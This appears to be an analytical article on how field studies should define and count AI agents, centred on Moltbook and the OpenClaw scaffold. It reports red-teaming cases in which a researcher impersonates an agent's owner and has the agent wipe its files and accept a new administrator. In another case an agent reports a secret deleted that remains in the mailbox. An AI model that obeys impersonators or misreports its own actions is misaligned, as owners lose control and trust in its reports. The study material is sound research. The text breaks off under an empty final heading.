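# Choosing the unit of analysis when counting AI agents in field studies

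## What a field study records, and five things it can count as one agent

An AI agent, as most current research uses the term, is a language model joined to software that lets it plan and carry out actions over many steps. Researchers increasingly study agents in use outside the laboratory, on social platforms, in markets and code repositories, and through the logs of companies that serve the models. These studies nearly always report a number of agents, and many of their other results depend on that number, including the activity of a typical agent and the map of who replies to whom. The number depends on what researchers decide, before counting, to treat as one agent. That decision sets the unit of analysis, the kind of thing a study counts and draws conclusions about.

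Suppose one person writes a script that registers 1,000 accounts on a forum and posts from all of them, using the same language model to write every post. Each account checks the forum every half hour, and the script opens a new conversation with the model each time. A researcher could count 1,000 agents (the accounts), 48,000 agents a day (the conversations), or one agent (the script, the person or the model). Each count is correct, but a researcher can go wrong by counting one thing and drawing a conclusion about another. For example, they might read agreement among the 1,000 accounts as 1,000 agents reaching the same view, when one person wrote the instruction behind all of them.

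### Field studies, simulations and the two kinds of unit

A field study observes agents that other people have set up for their own purposes. The researcher collects the traces the agents leave, often through a public interface, and may never learn who set them up or with what instructions. In a simulation, the researcher creates the agents and therefore knows how many there are. *Generative Agents*, a well-known 2023 simulation of a virtual town, had 25.

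In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) point out that designers of simulations give their agents goals, memory and a social context, which invites social behaviour. They describe the agents they studied on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, as running a short loop of instructions with no social incentive. A field researcher therefore starts without knowing what the agents are for or how many there are, both of which the designer of a simulation decides.

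The unit of observation is the kind of item the raw data record, such as a post on a forum, a transaction in a market, a commit in a code repository or a request in a provider's log. It is seldom what the study is about. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments on Moltbook and attributed them to about 185,000 active agents. Their units of observation are posts and comments, and their unit of analysis is the agent. Counting agents from such records requires a rule for deciding which posts and comments belong to the same agent.

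Records need to be checked for duplicates before anyone groups them. Zerhoudi and colleagues crawled Moltbook in several overlapping passes and retrieved 6,706,016 comments. Of the comment identifiers, 14,225 appeared two to four times, and removing the repeats left 6,691,460 comments. This small correction was easy because every comment has a unique identifier, but agents have no comparable marker.

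The same records can also serve several units of analysis within one paper. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, begin their study of Moltbook by treating the whole society as the unit and turn to individual agents later. For the society they convert each post $p$ into a vector $v_p$ that represents its meaning, and average the vectors of all $N_t$ posts published on day $t$:

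$$c_t = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{p} v_p$$

After the opening burst, the forum's average subject matter stayed steady (the averages of different days had a cosine similarity close to 1), while individual posts remained varied (their average similarity stayed low). Each post counts equally in $c_t$, so an account that posts 500 times in a day has 500 times the weight of an account that posts once. This weighting is right for a conclusion about the forum's content, but it means that $c_t$ is not the position of the average agent.

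### Moltbook and OpenClaw

Moltbook looks like Reddit, with posts, threaded comments, votes, and topical communities called submolts. Its founder, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, built it with his own agent. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he bought a Mac mini, installed OpenClaw on it, named the agent Clawd Clawderberg, and told it he wanted a forum where only agents could post directly.

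OpenClaw is an open-source scaffold, meaning the software around a model (prompts, tools, memory and a control loop) that makes it act as an agent. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025, and it has also been called Clawdbot and Moltbot. It runs continuously on the user's own machine with a model the user chooses. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe three components. A gateway manages connections and runs tools. Skills are text files that describe particular abilities. A heartbeat prompts the model to work through a checklist, by default every 30 minutes.

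OpenClaw agents use Moltbook through a skill. A person tells the agent to read the site's instruction file, and the agent registers an account with a single call to Moltbook's API, which requires no prior authentication. According to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), the call returns an access key and a link that a human can use to claim the account by confirming an email address and posting a verification code on X. Moltbook calls this person the owner. Before publishing a post, the site may also require a reverse captcha, a test meant to be passable for software but difficult for people.

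From then on, the agent fetches a file named heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows its instructions to read the feed and perhaps comment or post. Every agent that uses the skill in the standard way therefore gets its routine from the same file. Zerhoudi and colleagues traced six changes to the instruction files over 40 days. Hard limits on posting changed behaviour at once, whereas advice such as upvoting good posts had no effect until it became a step in the checklist. A redesign of the heartbeat file in early March halved the daily volume of posts. Accounts with different owners can change their activity at the same time simply because they share this file, which makes it harder to identify a common operator from common timing.

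Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). In an internal post quoted in The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*, Meta executive Vishal Shah described Moltbook as a registry of agents "tethered to human owners", and existing customers could keep using the site temporarily. It was still running when Exame collected data on 1 October 2026. By Moltbook's own count, it had 2.92 million registered agents, of which 7.3% had an owner.

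### A deployment in which the researchers knew the answer

Moltbook's data contain only accounts, so researchers have to infer what is behind each one. In *Agents of Chaos*, by contrast, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues built the agents themselves, so they knew. They ran six OpenClaw agents in February 2026 and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks interacting with them and trying to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage, ran around the clock, and communicated through Discord (a chat service) and email. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the other two (Doug and Mira) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

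The study was exploratory red-teaming (deliberate attack to find weaknesses), and Shapira and colleagues make no claim about how often the failures occur. It is useful here because the number of agents depends on how an agent is defined. They define an agent as the running OpenClaw system, a persistent service with tools, memory and means of communication, which gives six agents. Counting models would give two, and counting accounts would give more than six, since the agents used separate accounts for separate services.

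### Five units and their identity rules

Researchers can use a definition of an agent for counting only if it specifies when two recorded actions belong to the same agent, and when that agent begins and ends. The table gives such rules for five units, with the result of each for the 1,000-account case. In the second row, "context" means the text a model takes as input when it produces its next output.

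| Unit | Two actions belong to the same agent if | It begins when | It ends when | Count in the opening case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | the platform attached both to one account identifier | the platform registers the account | the platform or the holder deletes it | 1,000 |
| Model instance | one model produced both while running on one continuing context | a program first sends that context to the model | the program drops or replaces the context, or changes the model | 48,000 a day |
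| Session | both fall within one bounded task or conversation | a message, a timer or a task opens it | the task finishes or the software closes it | 48,000 a day |
| Scaffold (installation) | one configured copy of the software carried out both | someone launches and configures the copy | someone removes the copy | 1 |
| Operator | one person or organisation configured and ran the software behind both | that party takes control of its first agent | that party gives up control of its last | 1 |

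An account is an identity that a platform or service registers and links to actions. It is the easiest unit to count because the platform has already grouped the actions. But the count must use the permanent identifier rather than the display name. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of the agent Ash's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash refused the researcher's requests because the user ID had not changed. In a new private channel, the impersonation worked. Grouping those messages by display name would combine the researcher's account with the owner's.

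The start date of an account is also ambiguous. On Moltbook, a researcher could date an account from its registration, from when a human claims it, or from its first post. Only the registration date exists for every account, because some are never claimed or never post.

A model is a trained set of weights, which can run in many copies at once, and a model instance is one running execution of it on one context. Ash and Flux shared a model but never an instance. Counting models is useful for questions such as how many different systems are in the population, and that number may be very small. Instances are harder to count, because programs usually make a new call to the model for every output and send the conversation so far with it. Strictly, each call is a new instance. The table counts successive calls that extend the same context as one instance, which is closer to what people mean by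 one run of a model. Under this rule, an instance ends when the scaffold compresses the context to save space, as OpenClaw does when a conversation approaches its limit, because the model then works from a different text.

A session is a bounded stretch of activity on one task or conversation. It may involve several model instances, for example one before and one after such a compression. The number of sessions depends partly on how the operator configures the software. OpenClaw's heartbeats run in the agent's main session, so 48 heartbeats in a day are 48 turns of one session, but its scheduled jobs can run in isolated sessions. An operator who moves a half-hourly check from the heartbeat to a scheduled job can therefore turn one session into 48 without any change that a reader of the forum would notice.

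The word "scaffold" can mean a software product or one installation of it, and a count has to keep the two apart. OpenClaw the product is a single body of software that many people use. An OpenClaw installation is one copy of it, with its own passwords and keys and its own folder of files that hold the agent's name, persona, instructions and memory. The product is the right unit for asking whether agents built on OpenClaw behave differently from agents built on something else, but it is useless for counting a population because it would count most of the population as one agent. Shapira and colleagues use "agent" to mean an installation. The architecture they describe lets an owner put several installations on one virtual machine, so an installation is not the same as a machine.

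Counting installations also requires knowing how an agent was restarted. During an accidental exchange of messages that looked like an endless loop, the agents' owner took Flux down, and an agent called Flux appeared again in the planned repetitions afterwards. If an owner restarts a machine with its stored files intact, the old installation continues. If he builds a new one and gives it the old name and Discord account, only the account continues, but the chat log looks the same in both cases.

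The operator is the person or organisation that configures and runs an agent. Shapira and colleagues use the word "owner" for whoever initially configures the agent, has administrative control over it, and has the authority to change or revoke its permissions. Control is what matters for a count, because the named owner can be fictitious. The agent Jarvis, for example, worked for "Daniel Varga", a freelance designer from Austin whom the researchers had invented.

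There is a case for using the operator as the unit even when the software acts quickly and without supervision. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, give the example of trading programs on financial exchanges. These programs interact in great numbers, each for its own firm's profit, but they execute strategies that the firm fixed in advance, so Lee and colleagues conclude that any society there consists of firms. Their criterion is autonomy, meaning that decisions must occur mainly in the agent itself. Language-model agents have more left to decide than programs following a fixed trading rule, but how much more is an empirical question that an account's activity does not settle. Exame notes that the half-hourly routine keeps a Moltbook account busy without a human command for each action, while the operator may still have set its aims and subjects.

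### Why the five units do not nest

These units do not form a single hierarchy in which instances sit inside sessions, sessions inside accounts and accounts inside operators, so a researcher cannot count at the lowest level and add up. Suppose an installation such as Ash publishes a post on Moltbook (record A) and a message on Discord (record B) in one session, then sends another Discord message (record C) in a different session the next day. Grouping the records by account gives {A} and {B, C}, while grouping them by session gives {A, B} and {C}. Neither grouping is a subdivision of the other, so a researcher cannot get a count of accounts by adding up sessions, or the reverse.

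The other units don't correspond one to one either. An operator can hold any number of accounts, as in the opening case. One installation can also hold several. Ash had accounts on Discord, Moltbook and the email provider ProtonMail, so a researcher who pooled data from the three services would encounter Ash three times. Several installations can also share one account. Anyone with the access key of a Moltbook account can post through it, so two installations on different continents can use the same one.

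A single account can also use more than one model. OpenClaw lets the user choose the model and change it later, and its scheduled jobs can use a different model from the main conversation, so an account's morning post and evening comments may come from different companies' models. A session can also start subagents, which are further runs of a model that each take on part of the task, and these may use accounts that the parent session does not.

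An account can also remain after the software that uses it is gone. At a researcher's urging, Ash wiped its local email client to protect a secret and reported the secret deleted. Ash's owner then checked the mailbox on ProtonMail's website and found the message still there. The wipe had only removed the installation's access to the account.

### Hard cases

Suppose an operator switches an installation from Kimi K2.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 without changing its files or accounts. The account, the installation and the operator continue. The model instance ends, but the session may survive if the software passes the conversation so far to the new model. How much the switch matters depends on what determines the agent's behaviour. Li and colleagues found that Moltbook agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and they suggest that the course of an agent's posts is a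 property of its underlying model or its initial prompt. If the model determines it, a study of writing style should split the account's record at the date of the switch, if that date is known, while a study of reputation should keep the record whole because other agents respond to the account's name.

Memory makes the boundary between sessions less clear. Two of the Moltbook papers appear to contradict each other about it. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that the agents have no persistent memory across sessions, while Li and colleagues write that the platform has agent-level memory. OpenClaw's design partly reconciles these claims. A new session starts without the earlier conversation, but the installation keeps a curated long-term memory and a daily log as text files, which a later session can draw on. OpenClaw loads the curated file only in private sessions, and whether a session reads the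 daily logs seems to depend on the model following an instruction to do so. Shapira and colleagues found continuity between sessions fairly unreliable in practice.

In their logs, a fact could be present in the installation but absent from the session, or the other way round. When a researcher asked Ash in a private channel about a group channel conversation from the night before, Ash had no trace of it until the researcher pasted in the transcript. On another occasion, a researcher demanded that Ash delete everything it held about the lab's members. Ash removed the names from its files, but a second researcher showed that it could still identify the first because the names remained in the text of the running session. Under the rule in the table, carried memory does not turn two sessions into one, but it does mean that two sessions of the same installation are not independent of each other.

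The impostor who called himself Chris had Ash delete all its persistent files, change its name and accept a new administrator. The Discord account stayed the same, and so did the installation, if that means the same copy of the software kept running. Under a test that requires the files to stay the same, the installation ended, but that test is too strict because OpenClaw agents routinely edit their own instruction and memory files, and each edit would produce a new agent. It seems better to count it as the same installation and mark the wipe as a break in its record. Someone else controlled the agent for a time, so actions after the takeover belong to a different operator.

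A session that delegates to ten subagents involves at least eleven model instances, counting the parent. It has one installation and one operator, and one account if all eleven post with the same key. The session count depends on the log, since some software gives each subagent its own session identifier. A study that defines a session by its task should count those as part of the parent session. Lee and colleagues offer a principled reason for treating such a group as one agent. They argue that the planner, executor and reviewer in a coding system have different functions and no objectives of their own, so the whole system is the "minimal unit of independent action". That is convincing for questions about competition or bargaining, where a researcher needs to know who pursues an interest. It is less convincing for questions about how errors spread, because each instance has different text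 in its context, and a researcher who counts the group as one agent cannot see a false statement pass from one instance to another.

A test by Shapira and colleagues suggests that agents' own accounts can't settle what counts as one agent. They had Ash contact Flux on Discord to compare notes on recent projects. Flux's own messages came back to it in the channel tagged with its user ID, and it mistook them for messages from a second instance of itself. It explained that one agent was running in two sessions, or that someone had copied it from the same workspace files, and it published its source code for comparison with the supposed twin's. Ash correctly explained that Flux was reading its own words. The confusion lasted about six minutes, and there was only one Flux throughout, by account and by installation. A researcher who relied on what the agents wrote about themselves would have recorded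 two during that time. Ash's messages are no more reliable. In the dispute over its memory, Ash refused to delete the whole file because it would then cease to exist as a coherent agent, but another agent in the conversation argued that a memory wipe would not have that effect.

The last difficulty is a human who posts through an agent's account. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, researchers confirmed that one much-discussed post came from a person who had used a flaw in the site's database to write under an agent's credentials, although Li and colleagues describe Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop. A count by account assigns the post to that agent, but no model instance, session or installation produced it, and its author was not the agent's operator. Milder forms of human involvement are common. The accidental loop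 that led to Flux's shutdown turned out to include a user who prompted the agents every few messages to go on, and people initiated most of what the agents did during the whole experiment.

In a study of how models behave, the error can reverse a finding. When Shapira and colleagues prepared the mailbox that Jarvis managed, they told the agent to send emails containing its fictional owner's private details. Jarvis declined to send some details, including a Social Security number, and the researchers sent those by hand from the same address. Someone who later grouped the messages by account would conclude that the agent had disclosed the number.

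## How recorded actions are assigned to agents

The units a researcher can count depend on whose records they have. The platform where agents act, the company that runs the model, and the operator each keep a different part of the record, and an outside researcher usually gets only what the platform makes public.

| Observer | What it records | What it can count directly | What it has to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
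| Outside researcher | public posts, times, account names, sometimes a declared owner | accounts | sessions, installations, operators |
| Platform | the same, plus access keys and network traffic | accounts, keys | sessions, installations, operators |
| Model provider | requests, outputs, times, customer accounts | requests, customer accounts | sessions in customers' software, and what the agent did outside |
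| Operator | configuration, files and logs of the whole installation | its own accounts, sessions and installations | anything about other operators' agents |

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between what a platform can see and what a model vendor can see. In the paper's setup, the vendor hosts the language model and logs each call with its input, output, time, session identifier and customer account. The operator controls everything between the model and the outside world, including the prompts and tools. An investigator acting for a victim can see what the agent does but not the model calls behind it, while the vendor can see the calls but not the actions they lead to, so neither one alone can connect an action to an account.

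In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion by AI agents and began reconstructing it. OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in the evaluation that had produced the attack. Nobody knew whose agents were responsible until the two investigations were connected.

In one proposed method, the investigator plants distinctive content where the agent will read it, notes the time, and asks the vendor to search its logs for a short period around that time. A random reference code is enough if the operator's software passes it on unchanged. If the operator rewrites incoming text, the investigator instead plants a combination of features such as topic, tone and layout, and a classifier looks for it. This worked well in tests, although an operator who knew the list of possible features could make it much less effective, especially in short conversations.

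The results also show that any attempt at linking involves a trade-off between recovering true matches and avoiding false ones. With five features planted in a web page, a rule requiring four matches recovered 96.9% of the marked pages but wrongly matched 10.6% of unmarked ones. Requiring all five reduced false matches to 2.0% but also reduced recovery to 86.3%. Even at 2.0%, about 20 of 1,000 unrelated sessions running at the time would match alongside the right one. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the output as a list of candidates for review. The method has limited use in field studies because it traces one agent at a time, needs the vendor's cooperation and does not work for models that operators run on their own hardware.

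### What a provider can join together

A provider that studies its own logs has an enormous number of requests but often doesn't know which ones belong together. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) therefore used two units. For the company's public API, through which customers connect their own software to the Claude models, it analysed 998,481 individual tool calls (requests by the model to run code, send a message or use some other tool). For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it analysed whole sessions.

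Anthropic says it has no reliable way to group independent API requests into sessions, because it can see little of how customers build their agents. In principle it could match requests that repeat the same conversation so far, but this fails when a scaffold compresses its context or a subagent starts with a fresh one. In Claude Code, Anthropic controls the software at both ends and can follow the work from start to finish. A later Anthropic report on Claude Code was therefore able to count both sessions (about 400,000) and people (about 235,000) in the same data.

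The API results count tool calls, not agents. Software engineering made up nearly 50% of the calls, but its share of the agents may differ. If one coding agent makes 91 calls and nine other agents each make one call to send a reminder, coding accounts for 91% of the calls and 10% of the agents. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents deployments that make many calls in sequence.

A rate per action can also make a risk look smaller than it is when read as a rate per agent. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible one. Real actions aren't independent, so the 55% is only an illustration.

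### Linking accounts that share an operator

Outside researchers start from accounts and usually want to know which of them share an operator. Record linkage is the process of deciding which records or accounts belong to the same unit, and it starts with choosing candidate pairs to compare. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of Moltbook's first nine days, covers 27,270 accounts, which form about 372 million pairs. Researchers normally compare only pairs that already have something in common, such as an owner, part of a name or an identical post. This saves a lot of computing, but two accounts with nothing obvious in common never get compared, even if one person runs both.

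The next step is to measure signals for each pair. On Moltbook, the useful ones include:

- **Declared owner.** Two accounts claimed through the same X profile very probably share an operator. Different profiles prove much less, because one person can open many.
- **Timing.** *Agents in the Wild* divides time into ten-minute windows and takes the number of windows in which both accounts posted, divided by the number in which at least one did. The highest value was 0.953, for two accounts called VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness.
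- **Near-duplicate text.** Researchers look for identical posts, or for posts that share most of their short runs of characters.
- **Synchronised activity.** Several accounts comment on the same thread within seconds of each other.

Names can help too. *Agents in the Wild* found 141 accounts called coalition_node_ followed by a number.

The researcher then sets a threshold for deciding whether two accounts share an operator. How much a signal should count depends on how often it appears both in pairs that share an operator and in pairs that don't. Suppose that 80% of same-operator pairs show a certain signal, and only 1 in 10,000 other pairs do. Although the signal is 8,000 times as common among same-operator pairs, a pair that shows it has only about an 18% chance of sharing an operator if just 10,000 of the 372 million pairs do. A researcher who compares every pair therefore needs several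 reasonably independent signals. On Moltbook the signals often aren't independent, since the shared heartbeat file can make unrelated accounts alike in both timing and topic.

Identical posts from different accounts can wrongly suggest a single operator. *Agents in the Wild* reports that a short block of code for minting a cryptocurrency token called CLAW was posted 2,411 times under 136 account names, and treats these posts as the largest coordinated operation on the site. One operator may well have run all 136 accounts. But a minting command presumably works only if everyone who wants the token posts the same text, so the same records could come from 136 unrelated operators. Copied text of this kind shows that the accounts had a common source of instructions, but not that they had a common operator.

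The study's headline finding is that 3,734 accounts (13.7%) show at least one of four coordination signals. One of those signals is an account replying to itself, which may suggest crude automation but can't link one account to another. The 13.7% is therefore not the share of accounts that belong to a larger group.

Researchers face the same problem with cryptocurrency wallets. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) looks for Sybil wallets (many wallets that one party passes off as independent) when the attackers have hidden the payments connecting them. It compares wallets' transaction histories by compressing them together, since two similar histories then take up little more space than one. It presents the resulting groups to an auditor as candidates, which seems right for groups found from behaviour alone.

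### What one wrong link does

The last step is to group the matched accounts. If account A matches B, and B matches C, most methods put all three in one group even if A and C have nothing in common. This is logically correct if each account has only one operator, because sharing an operator is then transitive, but one wrong match can put unrelated accounts in the same group.

The standard way to measure those errors is to check every pair of accounts after grouping. Let $TP$ be the number of pairs that the method puts together correctly, $FP$ the pairs it puts together wrongly (false merges), and $FN$ the pairs that belong together but end up apart (false splits). Then

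$$\text{pairwise precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{pairwise recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Suppose two operators each run 50 accounts, and a method links each set into a chain with 49 correct links. Pairwise precision and recall are both 100%. If the method also wrongly links one account in the first group to one in the second, 98 of its 99 links (99%) are still correct, but grouping now produces one operator with 100 accounts. Only 2,450 of the 4,950 pairs of accounts in that group share an operator, so pairwise precision falls to 49.5%, while recall stays at 100%.

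If the method misses the link in the middle of one chain, it splits that operator's accounts into two groups of 25, and overall recall drops to about 74%. Researchers can require a new account to match several existing members of a group before it joins, which prevents many false merges but causes more false splits.

Precision and recall both require a set of pairs whose true status is known, and most Moltbook studies don't have one. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026), for example, reports 94% precision for its puppet-account detectors, based on a hand check of 200 flagged accounts. It reports no recall because no labelled set exists for the platform. Hand checks are also limited here because the person checking usually sees the same posts and times that the detector used.

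### Posting times as evidence of human control

Timing can also be used to tell whether a person was directing an account when it posted. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a separate study from that of Li, Li and Zhou, is the most ambitious attempt, covering 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 accounts over Moltbook's first fourteen days. Li reasons that an agent following its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts it at odd moments makes the intervals irregular.

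The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation $s$ of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{s}{\bar{x}}$$

An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li excluded comments, because agents may comment in reaction to others, and considered only accounts with at least five posts. That left 9,838 accounts, or 17.6% of all accounts in the study. Of these, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li reads as autonomous, 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li reads as human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between. The group Li reads as autonomous contains about 1,500 accounts, or 2.7% of all accounts in the study.

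The heartbeat makes an agent check the site regularly, but it doesn't make it post each time, so an agent can post irregularly even with no human involved. Suppose an agent checks on a perfect schedule and posts at each check with probability $p$. The coefficient of variation of its posting intervals is then $\sqrt{1-p}$, which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than 75% of its checks. An agent that posts at one check in ten would have a coefficient of 0.95 and count as ambiguous.

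The accounts that Li classes as autonomous also post more often than Li's explanation would predict. Li describes a cycle of four hours or more, which allows at most six checks a day, but these accounts had a median of 11.3 posts a day. They may be running on their own timers.

Li also used posting times to trace the origins of Moltbook's most famous stories, including claims of consciousness, a lobster religion called Crustafarianism and manifestos against humanity. None of six such themes began with an account that posted at clearly regular intervals. Li attributes four of them to human influence. For three, the reason is that the first account to raise the theme posted irregularly. For the fourth, the manifestos, it is that the theme became much rarer after a shutdown of the site. The conclusion may be right, but the first three attributions depend on irregular posting being a reliable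 sign of human influence.

### The shutdown as a test

Li compared the timing classes with promotional language and other signs of human involvement in the text, and with features of the owners' X profiles. Neither was significantly associated with timing. Li concludes that each measure captures a different aspect of human influence, but the result would be the same if posting regularity had little to do with human influence. Evidence that the timing classes are valid therefore has to come mostly from the shutdown.

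After a security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's access credentials. When it came back on 3 February, 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li's explanation is that people who were actively running their agents noticed and reconnected them first.

This test has several problems. The 36.9% doesn't match the 54.8% that Li reports for the full data. The shutdown's start date is also uncertain, since Li puts it on 31 January in one place and 1 February in another, and only the later date gives 44 hours. Elsewhere, Li says that autonomous agents resumed first because they needed no manual reconfiguration, which is the opposite of the explanation for the 87.7%.

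The shutdown also makes timing irregular, which is a more basic problem. An agent that posts 30 times, exactly every four hours except for one 44-hour gap in the middle, has a coefficient of variation of about 1.4, well inside the human-influenced class. Every account that posted both before and after the shutdown has this gap in its record, and Li's description of the method mentions no step that removes it. Accounts that returned quickly could therefore look irregular only because they had also posted before the shutdown. Even without the gap, a quick return would be little evidence of who was choosing the posts, because someone had to reconnect each agent after the reset, and a quick return shows that the operator was attentive.

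### Four accounts and a third of the comments

Li's evidence on linkage is stronger. Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those Li had collected for the first part of the study. Li's full collection holds only 11.6% of all comments made in the fourteen days, so the four accounts' share of all comments on the site could be quite different. The author field is blank for 39% of the comments in the full collection, so those comments can't be assigned to any account.

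Li argues that one person ran all four accounts. On 877 posts where more than one of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Almost all of their comments with usable timestamps came on a single day, 5 February, and the accounts targeted new posts with few votes. But the text of the comments is evidence against a single operator. Comments by different accounts in the set were no more alike than comments by the same account, and each account's comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts. Li suggests that several operators or deliberately varied prompts could explain this.

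Some of the timing evidence is also not very distinctive. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that comments across the whole site peaked at 2.2 million in one day between 4 and 6 February, so a burst on 5 February was not unique to these four. More than half of first comments also arrived within a minute of the post, so independent programs watching the same feed of new posts could comment at nearly the same time. A common operator still seems the likeliest explanation, given how often the four appeared within seconds of each other and how sharply they all stopped. But a careful study would report its results both with the four merged and with the four separate.

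### Irregular accounts that are plainly automated

Zerhoudi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against reading irregular timing as a sign of human control. They calculated the same coefficient for the 100 most active accounts that were still active at the end of their 40-day study, and classed 99 as irregular. Yet the median interval between actions was under four minutes for these accounts, and under one minute for many. The busiest account performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand.

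Programs can have irregular timing because they often work in bursts. If a script publishes ten posts a minute apart at the same time every day, the intervals between its posts have a coefficient of variation of about 3. Although nothing about its schedule is human, the script would fall in Li's most irregular class.

Zerhoudi and colleagues combined posts and comments and set the threshold for irregular timing at 0.7, while Li used only posts, dropped intervals under a second and set the threshold at 1.0. The 100 busiest accounts are also untypical by design. So we can't use Zerhoudi and colleagues' result to estimate how many of Li's 5,387 irregular accounts were automated. It does show that irregular timing is compatible with full automation. The 54.8% is best read as the share of classifiable accounts that posted irregularly.

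Regular timing doesn't prove autonomy either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that operators can write posting rules into an agent's configuration files. An operator could dictate a message there, and the heartbeat would publish it on schedule.

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that for any post an agent might have produced on its own, an operator could have written a private instruction that leads to the same text at the same time. Anyone who sees only the public record therefore can't tell the two cases apart for a single post, however much data they collect. Zerhoudi and colleagues make a partial exception for an agent that responds to a sudden event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, because it probably acted without one. A slow response doesn't show whether there was an instruction. Researchers can still compare populations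 of agents, but to find out who chose a particular post, they need access to the agent's configuration.

### What agent identifiers would add

Much of this guesswork exists because agents have no common identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one user's chat session. Each ID would contain a unique string and could include other information, such as the system's documentation, past incidents, or links to other instances it created.

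They argue that existing identifiers are too coarse for this. A user account distinguishes between users, but not between two agents with the same user. An API key identifies a user or device within one service, so it can't be used to track an agent across services. Their IDs would greatly improve session counts. Links from parent to child would also show that ten subagents came from one task, which platform records can't currently show.

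An ID is only useful for counting if it is hard to fake. Chan and colleagues want a system that can detect an altered ID, an ID forged in someone else's name, and a genuine ID attached to the wrong instance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that people could steal IDs. The Moltbook breach illustrates the risk, since it exposed about 1.5 million agents' keys, according to Li.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are unique within one domain, from global ones, which work across the internet. A researcher pooling records from several services would need a global identifier, or a table matching the local ones, to recognise the same agent in all of them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) also allows for an identifier that only marks that some agent took part. That would separate agents from people in a log, but it wouldn't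 show how many agents there were.

Session-level IDs would not identify larger units, such as installations and operators. Chan and colleagues' working definition leaves out memory, so two sessions of one OpenClaw installation would get two IDs, and nothing would show that they share files unless someone recorded the link. An operator who runs a model on their own hardware could decline to issue IDs. Operators who do use them could remain anonymous, because Chan and colleagues think that attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings. That limit protects privacy, which is a good reason for it, but a researcher could then know exactly how many sessions posted on a forum without knowing whether one person was responsible for them all.

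A registry of owners could fill this gap only if people used it. Few of Moltbook's registered agents have an owner, and one person could have claimed several of those under different email addresses and X accounts.

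## How the number of agents changes with the unit

On 2 February 2026, Moltbook's website showed about 1.6 million registered agents. On the same day, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, collected the site's posts and found that only 20,894 agents had written any. About two days earlier, the site's database listed around 17,000 human owners, according to *Hacking Moltbook* by Wiz, a cloud security company whose researchers had discovered that anyone could read the database. The numbers differ because the first is a count of registrations, the second of accounts that posted, and the third of owner records.

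A count of agents has to specify a unit $u$, an activity $a$ and a window of time $W$:

$$N(u, a, W) = \text{number of distinct units of kind } u \text{ that did } a \text{ at least once during } W$$

$N$ is about 1.6 million if it counts the accounts that registered between the launch and 2 February, but 20,894, or about 1.3% as many, if it counts the accounts that posted in that period. A published figure can also fall short of $N$ because the crawl missed records, so readers need to know how much of the site the crawl covered.

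The count also depends on how many posts an agent must have written to be included. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 39% of the agents in their data had written one post or none. A study that required at least two posts would drop all of these, and one that required at least six would keep about 21% of the agents.

### Registered, active and running agents

An agent that registered in January and never returned still counts towards Moltbook's registered total. Counts of active accounts have a milder version of this problem when the window is long. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi and colleagues observed 120,852 agents over 40 days, but the most on any single day was 33,790, on 11 February. By the last two days, 96.5% of the agents had stopped posting, which leaves about 4,200. All three totals count accounts, but the largest is nearly 30 times the smallest.

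Researchers can't get the number for a month by adding up the daily numbers, because an account that posts on ten days would count ten times. They need the identifiers behind each daily count to remove the repeats.

The number of agents running at one moment is smaller still. If each of the 33,790 accounts had checked the site every half hour and spent one minute on each check, about 1,100 would have been running at any given time. Many accounts didn't last long enough to do this. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found that the median observed lifespan of accounts in Moltbook's first twelve days was 2.48 minutes.

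### Published counts of Moltbook's agents

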